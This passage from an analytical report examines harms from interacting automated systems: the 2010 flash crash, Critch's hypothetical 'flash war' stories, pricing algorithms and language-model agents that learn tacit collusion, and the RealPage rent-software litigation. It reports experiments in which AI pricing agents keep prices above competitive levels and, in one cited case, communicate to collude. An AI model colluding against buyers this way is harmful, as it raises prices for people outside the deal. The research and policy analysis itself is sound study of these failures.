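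*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) offers a different incentive explanation, based on the reward for speed. In a continuous market, the computer matches each order as soon as it arrives, and among orders at the same price the earliest goes first. Suppose news raises the value of a share from $100 to $101 while someone's offer to sell at $100 is still standing. Only the first trader to reach that offer gains the dollar, even if the next arrives just a microsecond later. Every firm therefore has a reason to pay for a faster connection, even though the prize is no larger when they all do. The seller who was too slow to cancel the offer loses the dollar, and sellers who expect such losses will offer fewer shares or demand a higher price.

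They propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders over a short interval and then executes them together at a single price. A trader with an outdated offer would usually have time to withdraw it. If the offer was still there, fast traders would have to outbid one another for it, so the gain would go to the seller rather than to the first trader to arrive. Being a microsecond faster would matter only for news that broke at the very end of an interval.

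The E-mini records are consistent with a race of this kind. Kirilenko and colleagues studied trading on the three days before the crash. In the last 100 contracts traded before each rise in the best selling price, high-frequency traders did about 58% of the buying that used up the old offers, compared with 34% in general and 15% just after the price had risen. These traders seem to have been good at buying just before prices went up, but the data don't show whether they did this by reacting to other people's orders or by using information of their own.

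The speed race convincingly explains why markets filled up with systems that trade in fractions of a second and hold very little, but it explains the crash itself less well. If the market had used batch auctions, the fund's program would still have sold without a price limit, in one auction after another, to intermediaries that did not want to hold many contracts. Auctions might have reduced the hot-potato trading that made the program speed up, but they would not have brought in buyers for 75,000 contracts.

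### Spoofing and the question of blame

When the joint report appeared, Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit". In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) blamed a combination of bad economic news from Europe, disappearing buyers, one firm's large automated sale and the arbitrage that spread the shock to other markets. Euromoney's *Securities trading* noted that the official findings had not convinced everyone involved in trading.

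In April 2015, the US Department of Justice charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, an online encyclopedia, the charges covered spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders he intends to cancel. Just before the crash, Sarao had placed orders to sell E-minis worth about $200 million and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CFTC concluded that he was "at least significantly responsible for the order imbalances".

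It is hard to work out how much he contributed. The exchange shows everyone the size of the orders waiting near the current price, but not who placed them, so other traders could not tell that his would be cancelled. At the price of the fund's sale, his $200 million in orders comes to about 3,700 contracts, which is a lot when about 500 normally waited at the best price. But the fund's order was twenty times larger, and the fund actually sold. The study by Kirilenko and colleagues can't settle the matter because its records include only orders that led to a trade, and spoofing orders are meant to be cancelled before they trade.

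If the CFTC is right, the standard example of harm from interacting algorithms had a culpable actor and was partly a case of misuse. It would not count as structural under the fuller of Shah and colleagues' two definitions, at least if Sarao intended some of the harm. He may have intended only to mislead other traders, not to crash the market. The fund may also have been negligent, since it placed a huge order with no price limit on a day when traders were nervous. Even without Sarao, the thin market would have been dangerous, because the intermediaries would still have been unwilling to hold more contracts.

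### Human friction

People who trade by hand take time to read a price and place an order. They may suspect a mistake when a large company's shares cost one cent, and they sometimes refuse to sell. This human friction (delay, doubt and refusal) is usually a nuisance to their employers, but it can also weaken a feedback loop in which falling prices cause selling and selling causes prices to fall.

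People can make a crash much smaller by holding back some of the selling. Suppose that every one-point fall sets off automated selling that lowers the price by another 0.9 points, which sets off more selling, and so on. An initial drop of one point then becomes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. If people hold back a quarter of the selling at each step, because they doubt the price or refuse to accept it, each point leads to only 0.675 more, and the total fall is about 3.1 points.

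Delay leaves the steps the same size but gives other people time to act between them. Suppose someone willing to buy at the lower price needs five seconds to notice and respond. If each round of selling takes a tenth of a second, 50 rounds pass in that time and the price falls by nearly the full ten points. If a person takes ten seconds over each round, the price has fallen by only one point when the buyer responds.

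A firm that removes people from its trading gets all of the extra speed, but everyone in the market shares the loss of the damping effect those people had on price swings. This is the same social dilemma as in the game where two firms choose whether to keep human review. It is also a reason to think that the incentive account and the delegation account describe different stages of the crash. Commercial pressure explains why so little was left to slow trading by 2010, and the interaction between the systems explains what happened at 2:45.

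However, friction can also strengthen the loop if it keeps traders from buying. The CFTC and SEC found that fewer market makers were active during parts of the crash, and their caution, whether it came from a person or a program, left sellers with even fewer buyers. Stop-loss orders removed friction even from human decisions, because the small investors who placed them had decided in advance and had no chance to reconsider when the price became absurd.

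A trading halt, or circuit breaker, slows buyers and sellers equally. The safeguard that halted E-mini trading, called Stop Logic, applied when a chain of stop-loss orders would otherwise have moved the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was six points in either direction. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but not trade. The market then reopened with an auction like the one that starts each trading day. For five seconds, the exchange replaced continuous trading with something close to one of Budish, Cramton and Shim's batch auctions.

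SEC slides prepared less than three weeks after the crash show the rebound starting at this halt (SEC, 2010). A single event can't prove that the halt caused the rebound, but the timing suggests it, and nothing else in the official account changed so abruptly at 2:45:28. If the halt worked, it was probably because of the delay, since five seconds is long enough for a program to place new orders but hardly long enough for a person to investigate what has gone wrong.

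A pause on one exchange can fail if trading continues on others. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares that afternoon, including Accenture's, but brokers' systems sent the orders to other exchanges and trading venues, where there may have been fewer buyers, and prices kept falling. The pause in E-mini trading avoided this problem because the E-mini traded in only one place. Exchanges face the same dilemma as the firms, since an exchange that slows trading by itself may just lose the trades to other venues.

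The new rules for shares therefore applied everywhere at once. Within weeks, stock exchanges proposed pausing trading in a share across the whole market for five minutes if its price moved more than 10% in five minutes. The SEC chair told Congress that the pause would give markets a chance to attract buyers and sellers and establish a reasonable price. The rule was in force by October, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

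Exchanges have since automated a form of refusal too. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes the current safeguard for futures. The system can reject certain kinds of order, such as those to trade at any available price, if they would move the price too far too fast, while the market stays open. If the price moves beyond a further limit, trading pauses in both the contract and the options linked to it. CME Group justifies the pause as a brief opportunity to re-establish proper prices.

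These rules restore much of the delay and some of the refusal that human traders provided, without returning people to each trade. They depend on an exchange that every trader has to use, or on a regulator with authority over all the exchanges. Human doubt is harder to replace because someone has to specify in advance which prices are suspicious.

### Two flash wars

ARCHES includes a thought experiment about faster decisions outside financial markets. Critch and Krueger imagine that, ten years from now, half of humanity can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance quickly. But pollution could also grow so fast that it destroyed the environment, and people might try to seize power by force in a political landscape that was changing too quickly. Most safeguards in law and diplomacy depend on the other side also needing days or weeks to decide.

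Critch (2021) applies the worry about speed to war in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his "Flash War" stories, two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each hopes to deter an attack by threatening total retaliation. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction in one country's system starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, teams of people watch the systems' output, under public instructions to retaliate if they see an attack. A malfunction in one country's system misinforms one of the teams, and everyone dies in this version too.

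Critch uses the matching endings to argue that who makes the final decision can matter less than the process they are part of, here the practice of deterring major threats with major threats. The story is only limited evidence against human friction, because the people in the second version have been told to behave like the machines in the first. They add a little delay, but if they obey their orders they add no doubt or refusal. The story shows that a human presence is not enough to slow a crisis, but leaves open whether a person who was free to question the alarm would make a difference.

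The stories also aren't evidence of how likely either ending is, because Critch chose the endings. To estimate that, we would need to know how often warning systems raise false alarms and how often the people watching them disobey. If people disobeyed even half the time, the two versions would carry very different risks, although each could still end as Critch describes.

Critch accepts that both wars could also be called accidents, and that more reliable detection would make them less likely. A malfunctioning warning system is a control failure, and a working one would have prevented war that day. But the disaster also required the countries' distrust and their lack of any way to de-escalate. The flash crash similarly combined a badly instructed selling program with a market that had little capacity to absorb its mistakes.

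The comparison fails when it comes to how the crash ended. The exchange that ran the E-mini could stop all trading in it within a moment, and Nasdaq could cancel the most absurd share trades afterwards. Two hostile countries have no authority above them that can halt the fighting, and nobody can undo a missile strike. They would have to build any delay into their own systems, and each would fear that the other had not done the same.

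Critch thinks a slow war would probably be less likely to cause extinction than a flash war, because it leaves more chances for someone to make peace. But he also describes a slow war in which each side reluctantly keeps building more lethal robots until nobody is left. The two countries would have years to stop, but neither could safely stop alone.

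## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Two firms that let learning programs set their prices can end up charging more than they would if they competed, even though neither firm asked for this. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices high without agreement or communication. Antitrust policy mostly targets explicit agreements, so tacit collusion usually escapes it. This case fits the delegation account awkwardly, because the programs work well together and buyers pay higher prices as a result.

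### The pricing game

The best-known demonstration comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In their main experiment, two simulated firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. The firms set their prices at the same moment, see the result, and then do it again, period after period. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

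q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. A firm that raises its price loses some customers to its competitor and others to the option of buying nothing, which the 1 at the end of the formula represents.

If the game lasted only one period, each firm would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.925 and earn 0.34 from each. But when both firms charge 1.925, either can cut its price to about 1.66 and earn 0.41, which leaves 0.20 for the other. The firms therefore face much the same dilemma as the two firms deciding whether to keep human review.

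Firms can sustain high prices when they compete repeatedly. A firm that undercuts gains 0.07 once. If the cut leads to even one period in which both firms charge the competitive price, the firm loses more than 0.10 in that period, so undercutting doesn't pay. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain in this way, by punishing price cuts and rewarding restraint. High prices can also come from failing to find the most profitable price, and much of the later debate is about which of these explains the programs' high prices.

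### How the programs learn

The programs use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program can choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. It remembers only the two prices of the previous period, so it can find itself in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each situation s and price a, it stores a number Q(s, a), which estimates all the profit it will earn from now on if it charges a in situation s and chooses well afterwards. After each period, the program changes the one entry it has just tried:

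new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the algorithm has just earned, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for that situation. The learning rate α is 0.15 in the main experiment, so each new experience makes up 15% of the updated estimate. The discount factor δ is 0.95, so profit in the next period counts 95% as much as profit now.

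Suppose both firms have been charging a high price, and one program's entry for a price cut is 6.0. The program tries the cut and earns 0.41, but the best entry for the situation it then faces is only 5.0. The entry for the cut becomes 0.85 × 6.0 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 5.0) = 5.87. The cut was profitable at the time, but its entry fell because the situation it led to had a low value. If the competitor keeps answering cuts with low prices, the program will learn to avoid cutting, though it has no concept of a cartel or a price war.

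A program must also try prices that look bad, or it would never correct a wrong estimate. It chooses at random at first, and the probability of a random choice falls to about 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. Each program's competitor is also learning, and no general theorem guarantees that two such programs will reach stable choices. Calvano and colleagues therefore let them play until neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all of the sessions reached that point.

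### What the programs learned

Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The firms' profit gain is 0% under competition and 100% if they earn as much as a monopolist would. It was between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning rate and exploration tested, and averaged 85% over the 1,000 sessions of the main experiment. In about half of those sessions, each program was playing a best response to the other.

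To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let it return to its learned strategy. If both programs had been charging 1.78, the other program's next price was about 1.54, regardless of the size of the cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The program that had made the cut earned 3–4% less in the long run, and in over 95% of cases the cut that raised immediate profit most was unprofitable overall.

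The programs priced almost competitively when punishment couldn't work. Programs without memory could not respond to a price cut, and their profit gain was small. The gain was also small, at 16%, when δ was only 0.35, because later losses then hardly mattered. With more firms, the gain fell to 64% for three and 56% for four. Older laboratory studies found that people often colluded tacitly in pairs but almost never in groups of four or more, although some newer studies found that people did about as well as these programs.

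### German petrol stations

Unlike real firms, simulated firms have simple customers who never change. The main evidence from a real market is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but no public record shows which of them bought it. Assad and colleagues therefore looked for structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes in a station's pricing pattern that suggest automation. For example, a station that abruptly starts changing its price far more often has probably stopped setting it by hand. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software became widespread.

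Stations that buy pricing software may differ from the rest in other ways. A station with an ambitious new manager might adopt it and raise margins for unrelated reasons. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption by the headquarters of each station's brand to predict adoption by the station. Headquarters is unlikely to choose software because of conditions at one local station. But it could introduce other changes at the same time, and their effects would then be wrongly attributed to the software.

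In a working paper from 2020, Assad and colleagues estimated that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had competitors. A station with a local monopoly gained nothing, so the software probably wasn't raising margins just by estimating demand better. In markets with exactly two stations, the average margin didn't change when one station adopted the software, but it rose by 28% when both did. The price rises by much less than 28%, since a 28% increase on a margin of 8 cents a litre is a little over 2 cents.

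This is consistent with the programs having learned to collude, but the study had no access to the software's code. The stations may have bought programs that learn, or programs with fixed rules such as matching the competitor's price. They may also have bought from the same supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses possible collusion among one supplier's customers, which raises separate legal questions.

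### Language models as price setters

Firms can now have a general language model set prices by giving it instructions in plain English. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. Fish and colleagues tested pricing agents built on GPT-4 in nearly the same game that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It could communicate with its competitor only through prices.

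Fish and colleagues told every agent to maximise long-run profit and tried two versions of the instructions, neither of which mentioned collusion. One added that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability. The other added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs of 300 periods with each version, the agents set prices above the competitive level, and those given the first version earned profits close to a monopolist's. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with a much newer model, GPT-5.2, and prices were again above the competitive level.

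They also tested whether the agents' written notes affected their prices. They went back to an earlier point in a run, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Its price rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The notes had some influence, but the test doesn't show that the agents would punish a competitor that cut its price.

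*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested that directly by copying a market in the middle of a run, forcing one agent to cut its price in the copy, and comparing its competitor's behaviour in the two versions. Some response is normal, since even a firm that cares only about current profit lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of a competitor's cut. This weakens one of Fish and colleagues' arguments, which relies on their agents' prices tending to follow each other. An agent's price moved by only 0.10 (with the first instructions) or 0.02 (with the second) for each unit of its competitor's previous price. The two studies measured this slightly differently, but such small responses are weak evidence of punishment.

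Tran and Yu examined nine untrained language-model agents in the pricing game. Only one, GPT-5.2 under Fish and colleagues' procedure, punished price cuts, and only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Some of the other agents seemed to choose prices by their face value, since changing only the currency unit shifted the outcome between competition and monopoly.

They also trained a small language model against different competitors. Training against a program that copied its last price taught it to keep prices high. Training against a program that kept undercutting it taught it to match price cuts. Paired with a copy of itself, each of these agents earned about 96% of the possible gain over competition. Only the second kind punished price cuts, and only in four of nine training runs. Someone who saw only the prices and profits could not have told the two pairs apart.

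Experiments with other kinds of markets have had similar outcomes. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), where firms choose how much to produce, the four largest of five firms run by GPT-4 held output below the competitive level. Agents in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) divided several products among themselves and so competed less. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that automatically improving the agents' instructions made high prices more stable, and that the effect carried over to markets with different demand. These are all simulations. No study like the petrol station one has yet measured the effect of language models on prices in a real market.

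### Learning time

At a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. If a period lasts five minutes, that is about eight years, and few firms would wait so long or pay for so many random prices. But the programs started to earn more than competitive profits much earlier. Firms can also train a program in a simulation before using it, although the simulated competitor may behave differently from the real one.

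More efficient methods may need less time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes a class of algorithms that, in some runs of the same game, learned collusive pricing much faster than Calvano and colleagues' programs. Language models are the strongest evidence against the objection, since Fish and colleagues' agents charged high prices within 300 periods without any training on the market. It is still unclear whether those high prices would last if a competitor really tried to undercut them.

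### Strategy or poor exploration

A more fundamental objection is that the programs charge high prices because they explore too little. A Q-learning program updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. If it stops experimenting while its estimate for a lower price is wrong, it may never find out that the lower price would earn more. Economists call it spurious collusion when this keeps prices high without any threat of punishment. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted programs also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that programs that explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies.

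Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (October 2026) challenged that reply in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, the most thorough test so far. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the original game and found the same high prices. A forced one-period price cut again led to a drop and a recovery, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which a cartel would have little reason to punish, its competitor usually responded with a drop and recovery too.

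In another test, the programs faced a scripted competitor that kept its price high until a rival undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. A program that had learned to account for punishment would not have undercut this competitor, but 77% of the programs did so within four periods.

Finally, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each program's actual partner, with as many price cuts as needed, and found that it would have raised profits by an average of 17.5%. The single price cut in Calvano and colleagues' test fails because the program then returns to its old strategy, whereas a program following a better plan would anticipate its partner's reactions and keep exploiting them. On this evidence, prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they find such plans. The training period was fixed, but in five pairs trained until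 their strategies were stable, the best plan would still have raised profits by 10.4%.

Both sides found that prices usually returned to the same level from any starting point. Calvano and colleagues reported this first, in 92% of sessions, and took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later found it in 89% of pairs, but concluded that it is not evidence for or against punishment, since prices would return after any disturbance.

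Calvano and colleagues have stronger evidence that small price cuts are costly, because after a small forced cut both programs lowered their prices further before recovering. Tran and Yu also classify the response of Q-learning programs in this game as punishment, because it is larger than a firm maximising current profit would make and the cut loses money. So the programs deter a simple price cut, but the audit gives good reason to doubt that they would deter a competitor who planned ahead, though buyers pay the same price whether or not they would.

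### Identical programs

Tacit collusion may be easier when competitors use the same algorithm, and easier still when their programs have learned together. When Calvano and colleagues gave their trained programs new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off before they changed the partners, and prices fell most of the way to the competitive level and stayed there. The programs had thus learned behavior that was useful almost only with the partner they had trained with.

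Different kinds of agent have even more trouble colluding with each other. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), when Q-learning programs competed with language models, prices stayed close to the competitive level over 1,000 periods. But that is a very short test for Q-learning, which normally needs hundreds of thousands of periods to collude even with a copy of itself. The paper also found that adding competitors eventually weakened collusion among language models. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two agents, 36% with three, and only 3% with five.

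But competitors do not have to be identical to keep prices high. Fish and colleagues paired an agent that had the first set of instructions with one that had the second, and both still charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the instructions about undercutting earned more, so a firm may have a reason to choose the less collusive instructions. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) finds that differences in pricing technology can increase collusion. And if most sellers use the same few language models, their agents may be very similar anyway.

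### Whether buyers are stakeholders

By the sellers' standards, delegation succeeds. Each firm asks for profit and gets more than it would under competition, so there is no control failure in the ordinary sense and no cooperation failure either. With a profit gain of 85%, each firm earns about 0.32 per period, about 5% less than the 0.34 it would earn under a monopolist. Under Sourbut and colleagues' theorem, this small shortfall would count as the loss, because the theorem covers only the welfare of principals.

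Calvano and colleagues' demand formula can also be used to estimate what buyers lose. The firms reach a profit gain of 85% if both charge about 1.77, which is 20% above the competitive price. Together they earn about 0.19 more per period than under competition, while buyers lose about 0.26 in consumer surplus, the difference between what the products are worth to them and what they pay. The firms don't gain the remaining 0.07, because it comes from sales that no longer take place. The harm arises because the systems coordinate well, as in the example of the two firms that both automate at an outsider's expense.

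Critch and Krueger use "stakeholder" for people who delegate, and the buyers delegated nothing. A defender of the delegation account might broaden the word to include anyone the systems affect. The case would then count as a multi/multi failure, because the sellers' programs failed the buyers. But any harm from a computer program would also be a failure of delegation, however well the program served its owner, and the account would no longer explain why anyone was harmed.

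The reply is better if buyers do become principals, with AI systems that shop for them. Such systems could compare more sellers or wait for a lower price, so on this account, margins should be smaller where buyers use them, which researchers could test. The systems on both sides could also make a deal. If the buyers paid the sellers 0.22 per period to return to the competitive price, everyone would be better off than under collusion. In that sense, the high price would be a failure of cooperation among principals.

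However, this describes the victims of a cartel as people who failed to pay it to stop. Most people would say buyers are entitled to competitive prices without paying extra for them. We can't derive that judgement from the delegation account, because it takes each principal's starting position as given. We need a separate view about what sellers may do to buyers, and that view then provides most of the explanation for why the outcome is bad.

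The harm at the petrol stations is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because changing one owner's behaviour would not have removed the risk. In a town with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software, so one owner could presumably have ended the increase there by going back to setting prices by hand. But the risk in other towns would have stayed the same, and a new owner could have bought the software again.

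### An old incentive and a new ability

Incentives explain why sellers want high prices, but they explain less well why prices rose when they did. Two neighbouring petrol stations had the same reason to keep margins high in 2010 as in 2018. By 2018, however, software could coordinate their prices without any talking between the owners, who had found this difficult to do themselves. The German study comes close to testing what happens when the systems change and the incentives stay fixed. If its estimates are right, the change in systems caused the rise in prices.

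The delegation account is right that the ability of AI systems to cooperate matters, but here more of it is worse. The ability to talk and make reliable promises would let delegates solve the assurance game, but in a market it would also make it easier for them to form a cartel. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models could communicate by means other than prices and did so to collude.

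Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that in nearly every pair of programs they tested, at least one could have earned more by changing its strategy. If they are right, the incentive account has a further problem, because it treats a harmful choice as rational for each actor. Prices would stay high here because the programs are too limited to find a profitable way to cheat. This resembles the dilemma in which disobedient delegates left both firms better off, except that here buyers pay the higher prices. A more capable program might learn to exploit its partner and bring prices down, or it might learn to punish cheating properly and keep them up.

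It is also unclear how long no one will be to blame for this harm. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* that algorithms can learn to collude without human intervention, oversight or even knowledge. Fish and colleagues show with an example that a shopkeeper who asks ChatGPT whether it will collude may receive a sincere-sounding promise that it won't. That shopkeeper has acted in good faith, but a chain that has watched its margins rise after every competitor bought similar software can less easily claim to have done so. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

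Regulators could make it harder for the systems to collude. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulation of the firm's market, which they could never do with a human manager. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results imply that a new competitor or a retrained program would disrupt the coordination, at least until the programs learned to coordinate again. Regulators might also fine firms for high prices regardless of the cause, but they would then have to determine the competitive price.

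## Rent-setting software shared by many landlords

RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords who compete for the same tenants, and for years it used confidential data from all of them. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight state attorneys general sued the company, alleging that it had weakened competition between landlords. In the delegation grid, this case is multi/single because many landlords hand the same task to one system. It is less clear that this is also a harm without a culpable actor, because the authorities and the tenants who sued accused specific companies.

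### How the software set rents

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the allegations against RealPage and describes its three products. Two, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management (AIRM), took data directly from the programs landlords used to manage leases and collect rent. The data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers, tenants' replies to those offers and occupancy forecasts. Competitors could look up a flat's advertised rent but could not see this data. The third product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), used data that landlords typed in, which had sometimes included competitors' confidential figures.

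AIRM used three predictive models. One estimated how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat in a particular building. The other two estimated how likely an existing tenant was to renew, one before the landlord had approved a new rent and the other after. RealPage trained the models on nonpublic data from many landlords. When a landlord ran the program, it combined the models' predictions with other information, including competitors' data, and recommended a rent for each floor plan.

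Rules called guardrails could override the models' recommendations, and the Justice Department alleged that they tended to push rents up. The later settlement requires any limits on increases and decreases to be symmetrical. Unequal limits can keep the average rent above the average recommendation. Suppose the recommendations alternate weekly between $1,000 and $1,050, and the program can make the full increase but can't cut the rent by more than 2% at a time. The rent then moves between $1,050 and $1,029, averaging about $1,040, while the average recommendation is $1,025.

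Landlords could reject a recommendation, but former RealPage employees told ProPublica in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90% of them. The complaint's explanation, summarised in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2024), is that RealPage pressed landlords to switch on a setting that accepted recommendations automatically, and that anyone who wanted to reject one in AIRM had to give a business reason separately for each floor plan. The amended complaint (Federal Register, 2025) adds that RealPage's pricing advisors acted as a "check and balance" on property managers. An employee who agreed with a recommended rent increase therefore had nothing to do, while one who wanted a lower rent had to fill in paperwork and convince an advisor.

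As in the pricing game, each landlord could gain by undercutting the rent that is best for the landlords as a group. If the allegations are right, the effort of rejecting a recommendation helped deter them from doing so, as punishment does in a cartel.

### The effect on rents

Pricing software can raise rents without coordination between landlords, by detecting growth in demand sooner. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate this effect from that of coordination. They identified by hand which management companies had adopted pricing software between 2005 and 2019, and matched this to rents and occupancy in the 50 largest US metropolitan areas. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used the software.

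During the recession of 2008–2010, buildings that used the software charged lower rents and had fewer empty flats than similar buildings without it. During the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged higher rents and had more empty flats. A cartel would have no reason to cut rents faster than other landlords in a recession, so the software did help landlords respond to the market, and some tenants benefited.

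But Calder-Wang and Kim also found that users charged more, and filled fewer flats, in neighbourhoods where many other buildings had the same software. If the software only gave landlords better information, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as its use spreads. Rising costs could also explain higher rents and lower occupancy, so Calder-Wang and Kim built a model of tenants' choices in ten cities and used it to infer landlords' costs from actual rents, once assuming that each landlord maximised its own profit and once assuming that users of the same software maximised their joint profit. The joint-profit assumption fitted better among users of YieldStar and among users of LRO, two programs that belonged to different companies until RealPage bought LRO in December 2017. They found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. After the purchase, the test for coordination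 across the merged company was inconclusive.

They estimate that joint pricing added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each affected flat in 2019. For the 4.2 million flats priced with the software, that comes to about $1.26 billion a year, although they put the total at about $1.5 billion. They had no access to the algorithms, and they say they found rents that look like the result of coordination but did not detect any act of coordination.

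The Council of Economic Advisers estimated a much larger figure: $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and $3.8 billion for 2023. Its method depends on how many tenants leave when rents rise. According to the Council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024), a building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 4.79% of its demand if it acts alone, but only about 1.93% if all buildings do the same. The Council placed each group of software users between these two values according to the group's market share.

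A simplified calculation gives the effect in dollars. A landlord that maximises profit sets its margin, as a share of the rent, at one divided by the percentage of demand it would lose by raising the rent 1%. If a building acting alone charges $1,500, its margin is 1/4.79, or 21%, and its cost is about $1,187. If a quarter of the city's flats then price together, the loss of demand falls to 4.79 − 0.25 × (4.79 − 1.93) = 4.08%, the margin rises to about 25%, and the rent rises to about $1,573.

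This method assumes that landlords coordinate and then calculates what that costs tenants. The evidence for the assumption and the two values for lost demand come from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, so the White House figure does not independently confirm theirs. The Council calls its total a lower bound, since landlords without the software can also charge more when their competitors do. However, PYMNTS published an argument, based on work by the economists Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, that landlords gain little from coordinating rents when buildings are nearly full. Tenants who leave an expensive building have few empty flats to move to, so competition does little to hold rents down even without coordination, which would explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is small.

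Pooled data might also raise rents while landlords are still competing, because a landlord who learns from competitors' leases that demand is strong will charge more. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish rents that better information could explain from rents so high that landlords would need to punish one another to sustain them. Until such work produces results, $25 is the better of the two estimates, but some of it may come from shared information rather than coordination.

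RealPage denies wrongdoing. When the Justice Department sued, the company called the allegations "baseless", according to Multifamily Executive's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Alleged Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*. It has since complained of misinformation about how its software works, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

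### Settlements without a verdict

The Justice Department argued that the landlords had made two kinds of unlawful agreement through their contracts with RealPage, one to share confidential data and one to align their pricing by using the software as designed. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software. The company settled in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in 2026. The settlement does not require RealPage to admit anything, according to WSOC-TV.

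With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data when it calculates a rent. It may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a current lease. If a new building has too little history, RealPage may use another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area, because competing buildings priced from the same data would tend to have similar rents. RealPage must also let landlords reject recommendations freely and choose their own limits for automatic acceptance. An outside monitor will check its compliance for three years.

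Several landlords have also settled with the government. The largest, Greystar, manages over 820,000 flats and agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), a settlement with another landlord, includes no finding or admission of wrongdoing.

Tenants had meanwhile brought their own class actions against RealPage and about 50 owners and operators. On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million, as Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The fund is for people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025. It is less than a third of what Calder-Wang and Kim's $25 a month would cost tenants in a single year. According to the official settlement website, run by Angeion Group, the court "has not decided who is right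 or wrong".

The litigation isn't over. The tenants' settlements cover 41 property companies but not RealPage itself, according to the Swedish business site Realtid. *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims* (Perlman, 2026) reports that a court in North Carolina refused to dismiss the states' claims against RealPage. A separate case by the District of Columbia has lost its March 2027 trial date, according to *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* (Monterose, 2026). Many defendants have paid to settle, but the settlements leave open whether any of them broke the law.

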